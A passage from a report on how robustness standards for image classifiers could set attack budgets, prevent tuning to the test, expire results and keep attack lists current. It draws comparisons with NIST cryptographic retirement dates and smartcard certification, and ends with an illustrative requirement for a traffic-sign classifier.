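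A single pass mark at a single budget also gives developers an incentive to do well at exactly that point. HEART Library's *Evaluation Metrics*, the guidance for a software package that runs such tests, recommends measuring performance as a function of attack effort, such as the size of the change or the number of queries. Scores at a series of budgets would reveal a product whose accuracy collapses just beyond the limit.

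### How quickly scores age

RobustBench gives some idea of how long a test result lasts. Only four of its 99 CIFAR-10 entries have an AutoAttack score more than one percentage point above their lowest known score. All four add something to an ordinary trained network, such as a filter or an unusual kind of layer. One entry's score fell from 71.28% to 64.20% when someone attacked it with altered images computed on the simpler network it was built from.

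Results for plain adversarially trained models therefore seem to stay accurate for longer than results for unusual defences, which can become badly outdated. This may be because researchers have spent less effort attacking the plain models, although several have been public since 2018 or 2019. A standard could use this pattern to decide which products to retest first.

### Preventing training for the test

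A provider can tune its system to any test it knows in detail. To prevent this, the tester can keep some attacks secret. This is fair to the provider if the secret attacks stay within the published rules, because the provider then knows which changes to expect, how large they may be and how much effort the tester may use. Only the algorithm, the random starts and the test pictures need to be secret.

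A provider who fails a secret attack can't check the result, and the attack stops being secret once the provider sees the altered pictures. The tester can handle both problems by releasing the code and pictures after each round and preparing new ones for the next. RobustBench relies on openness instead, and accepts outside attacks partly to stop developers from over-adapting their defences to AutoAttack. A standard can use both methods, with secret attacks for the first test and public challenges afterwards.

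Independent testers also help, but only if the provider can't seek out a lenient one. Under the IEEE standard, an outside laboratory generally works at the provider's request and with its permission, so the provider can do exactly that, or abandon a test that is going badly. A public authority could instead assign the laboratory and require it to file the result whether or not the product passes.

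None of this protects buyers after the sale. Eurosmart (2022), an industry association for secure chips, says the security of a passport's embedded software inevitably erodes over a typical ten-year life because people keep finding new weaknesses. A car can stay on the road even longer. An expiry date forces a new test, and a retest rule requires one sooner if someone publishes a stronger attack.

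### Retirement dates in cryptography

Cryptographers have used such rules for years. *Transitioning the Use of Cryptographic Algorithms and Key Lengths* (Barker and Roginsky, 2024) is a draft revision of the US guidance on which cryptographic methods federal agencies may use. NIST first published the guidance in 2011 and revised it in 2015 and 2019. The draft measures strength in bits. Each extra bit roughly doubles an attacker's work, so breaking a 128-bit system takes about 65,000 times as much work as breaking a 112-bit one. Federal agencies must use at least 112 bits, and the owner of the data decides whether the data needs more.

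This combination of a fixed minimum and a local decision above it would also suit robustness standards. The draft's four statuses would suit them too, because they avoid a sudden switch from "safe" to "unsafe". The right-hand column shows how the statuses might apply to a robustness test.

| Status | Meaning in cryptography | Possible meaning for a robustness test |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable | Approved for use | New products may rely on a pass |
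| Deprecated | Usable with some risk, which the data owner must assess | New products may rely on it if the buyer accepts the risk |
| Disallowed | No longer allowed for the stated purpose | New products need a stronger test |
| Legacy use | Only for data that already has this protection, with no more trust than unprotected data | Products already sold may keep running, but operators must not count on their robustness |

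The draft gives dates years ahead. SHA-1, an old method for computing a file's digital fingerprint, is deprecated until the end of 2030 and disallowed for protecting new data after that. The draft also includes a question for readers about whether the same date would be an unacceptable burden for another group of methods.

Dates can slip, however. NIST had planned to require 128 bits from January 2031, but for digital signatures the draft only deprecates 112 bits after 2030, so that users can move directly to methods that resist quantum computers. A NIST timetable reproduced by NAESB, a standards body for the North American energy industry, disallows 112-bit signatures after 2035. Barker and Roginsky would still make the move to 128 bits mandatory if attacks on 112-bit signatures became viable.

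A robustness standard could copy this pairing of a planned date and an emergency trigger, but it couldn't set its dates with the same confidence. NIST can retire a weak method because a stronger one is available, and a longer key mainly takes more computing time. A committee that raises its perturbation budget from 4/255 to 8/255 may find that no product passes, or that the products that pass make many more mistakes on ordinary inputs. It should therefore schedule a review of the pass mark, based on trial results, instead of committing to a higher mark in a fixed year.

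### Attack lists outside the standard

Smartcard certification stays current by keeping the list of attacks outside the standard. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, must update the EU scheme's scoring document, *Application of Attack Potential to Smartcards* (2024), "whenever needed" and submit changes to the European Cybersecurity Certification Group for endorsement. The document, which draws on the experience of an expert group on hardware attacks, was first published in January 2024 and last updated in December 2025.

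PSA Certified, a scheme for chips in connected devices, uses a public list of attacks. The 2022 edition describes attacks such as copying a chip's memory and includes a table for scoring them (PSA Certified, 2022). GlobalPlatform's *PSA Certified™ Attack Methods* (2025) is a newer edition, and its terms allow for further updates.

A European draft standard for tamper-resistant chips combines the two parts. It aligns its security measures with AVA_VAN.4 and AVA_VAN.5, two fixed levels of Common Criteria, and uses separate guidance for the current state of attacks on smartcards, according to the draft's catalogue entry (iTeh Standards, *prEN 50764:2026*, 2026).

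An AI standard could similarly fix the permitted changes, the budget, the attacker's knowledge, the minimum effort and the pass mark, and leave the list of required attacks to an expert group that meets every year. Updating the list would be much faster than revising the standard, but it would give the group a lot of power, since one new attack can turn a pass into a fail. The group should therefore publish the evidence for each addition and the date from which new tests must include it. Providers also need to know which edition of the list applies to a test already under way.

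### A requirement for a traffic-sign classifier

A weak requirement for the invented traffic-sign classifier might read:

> The classifier shall withstand small adversarial changes. The provider shall test it with a recognised attack, such as FGSM, and the classifier shall label at least 60% of the attacked pictures correctly.

A provider can meet a strict-sounding numerical requirement with a single-step test if the standard lets the provider choose the distance measure, the perturbation size, the attacker's knowledge and the search effort.

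The following version fixes all five choices and adds rules for keeping the result current. Every number in it is illustrative.

> 1. **Permitted changes.** The attacker may change colour values in the picture that the classifier receives, put one sticker of any pattern on the sign, or do both.
> 2. **Size.** No colour value outside the sticker changes by more than 4 out of 255 (L∞). The sticker covers at most 10% of the sign, and people can still read the sign.
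> 3. **Attacker knowledge.** The tester has the parameters, the code and a full description of any defence.
> 4. **Search effort.** The tester runs AutoAttack on the colour values. For stickers, alone and combined with colour changes, the tester runs 200 steps of PGD from each of 10 random patterns and positions, then keeps doubling the number of steps until a doubling lowers the score by less than one point. Two people from an independent laboratory then spend 40 hours each designing attacks on this classifier.
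> 5. **Acceptance threshold.** The test uses 10,000 randomly chosen pictures that the provider has never seen, including 1,000 of stop signs. Without an attack, the classifier labels at least 9,800 correctly. For at least 6,081 pictures, including at least 626 of the stop signs, its label stays correct under every attack.
> 6. **Validity.** The result applies only to the tested version and expires after two years. The provider retests within 90 days if anyone publishes an attack permitted by clauses 1 to 3 that lowers a passing classifier's score by five points or more.

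The 60% comes from the second row of the harm calculation, and the extra pictures allow for sampling error. Counting stop signs separately keeps good results on harmless signs from hiding failures on dangerous ones.

The missing details can determine whether a model passes. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) reports a CIFAR-10 model with 60.44% accuracy under FGSM, 52.70% under 20 steps of PGD and 48.10% under AutoAttack. With a 60% pass mark, this model would pass under the weak wording but miss the mark by almost 12 points under AutoAttack. A model that has gone through catastrophic overfitting could also pass under the weak wording.

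The full version requires new pictures of traffic signs because results from one set of images may not carry over to another. N-FGSM, a single-step training method, does well on CIFAR-10, but *SORA* reports that a model trained with it kept only 1.90% accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255 on PathMNIST, a set of medical images.

| What a reader wants to know after a pass | Weak version | Full version |
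|---|---|---|
| How large an attack the classifier withstood | Unknown | Up to 4/255 and a 10% sticker, on about 60% of similar pictures |
| Whether a longer search would break it | Unknown | Not with the stated effort; a better attack still might |
| Whether two products faced the same test | No | Yes, except for the 80 hours of tailored attacks |
| Whether the result is still current | Unknown | Yes, until it expires or a retest is due |

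Even the full version doesn't show that the car is safe, because the classifier's score doesn't cover a sticker twice the permitted size or cruder attacks such as a bag over the sign. The car maker has to include these attacks in its estimate of harm and rely on the map, the brakes and the driver to deal with them.
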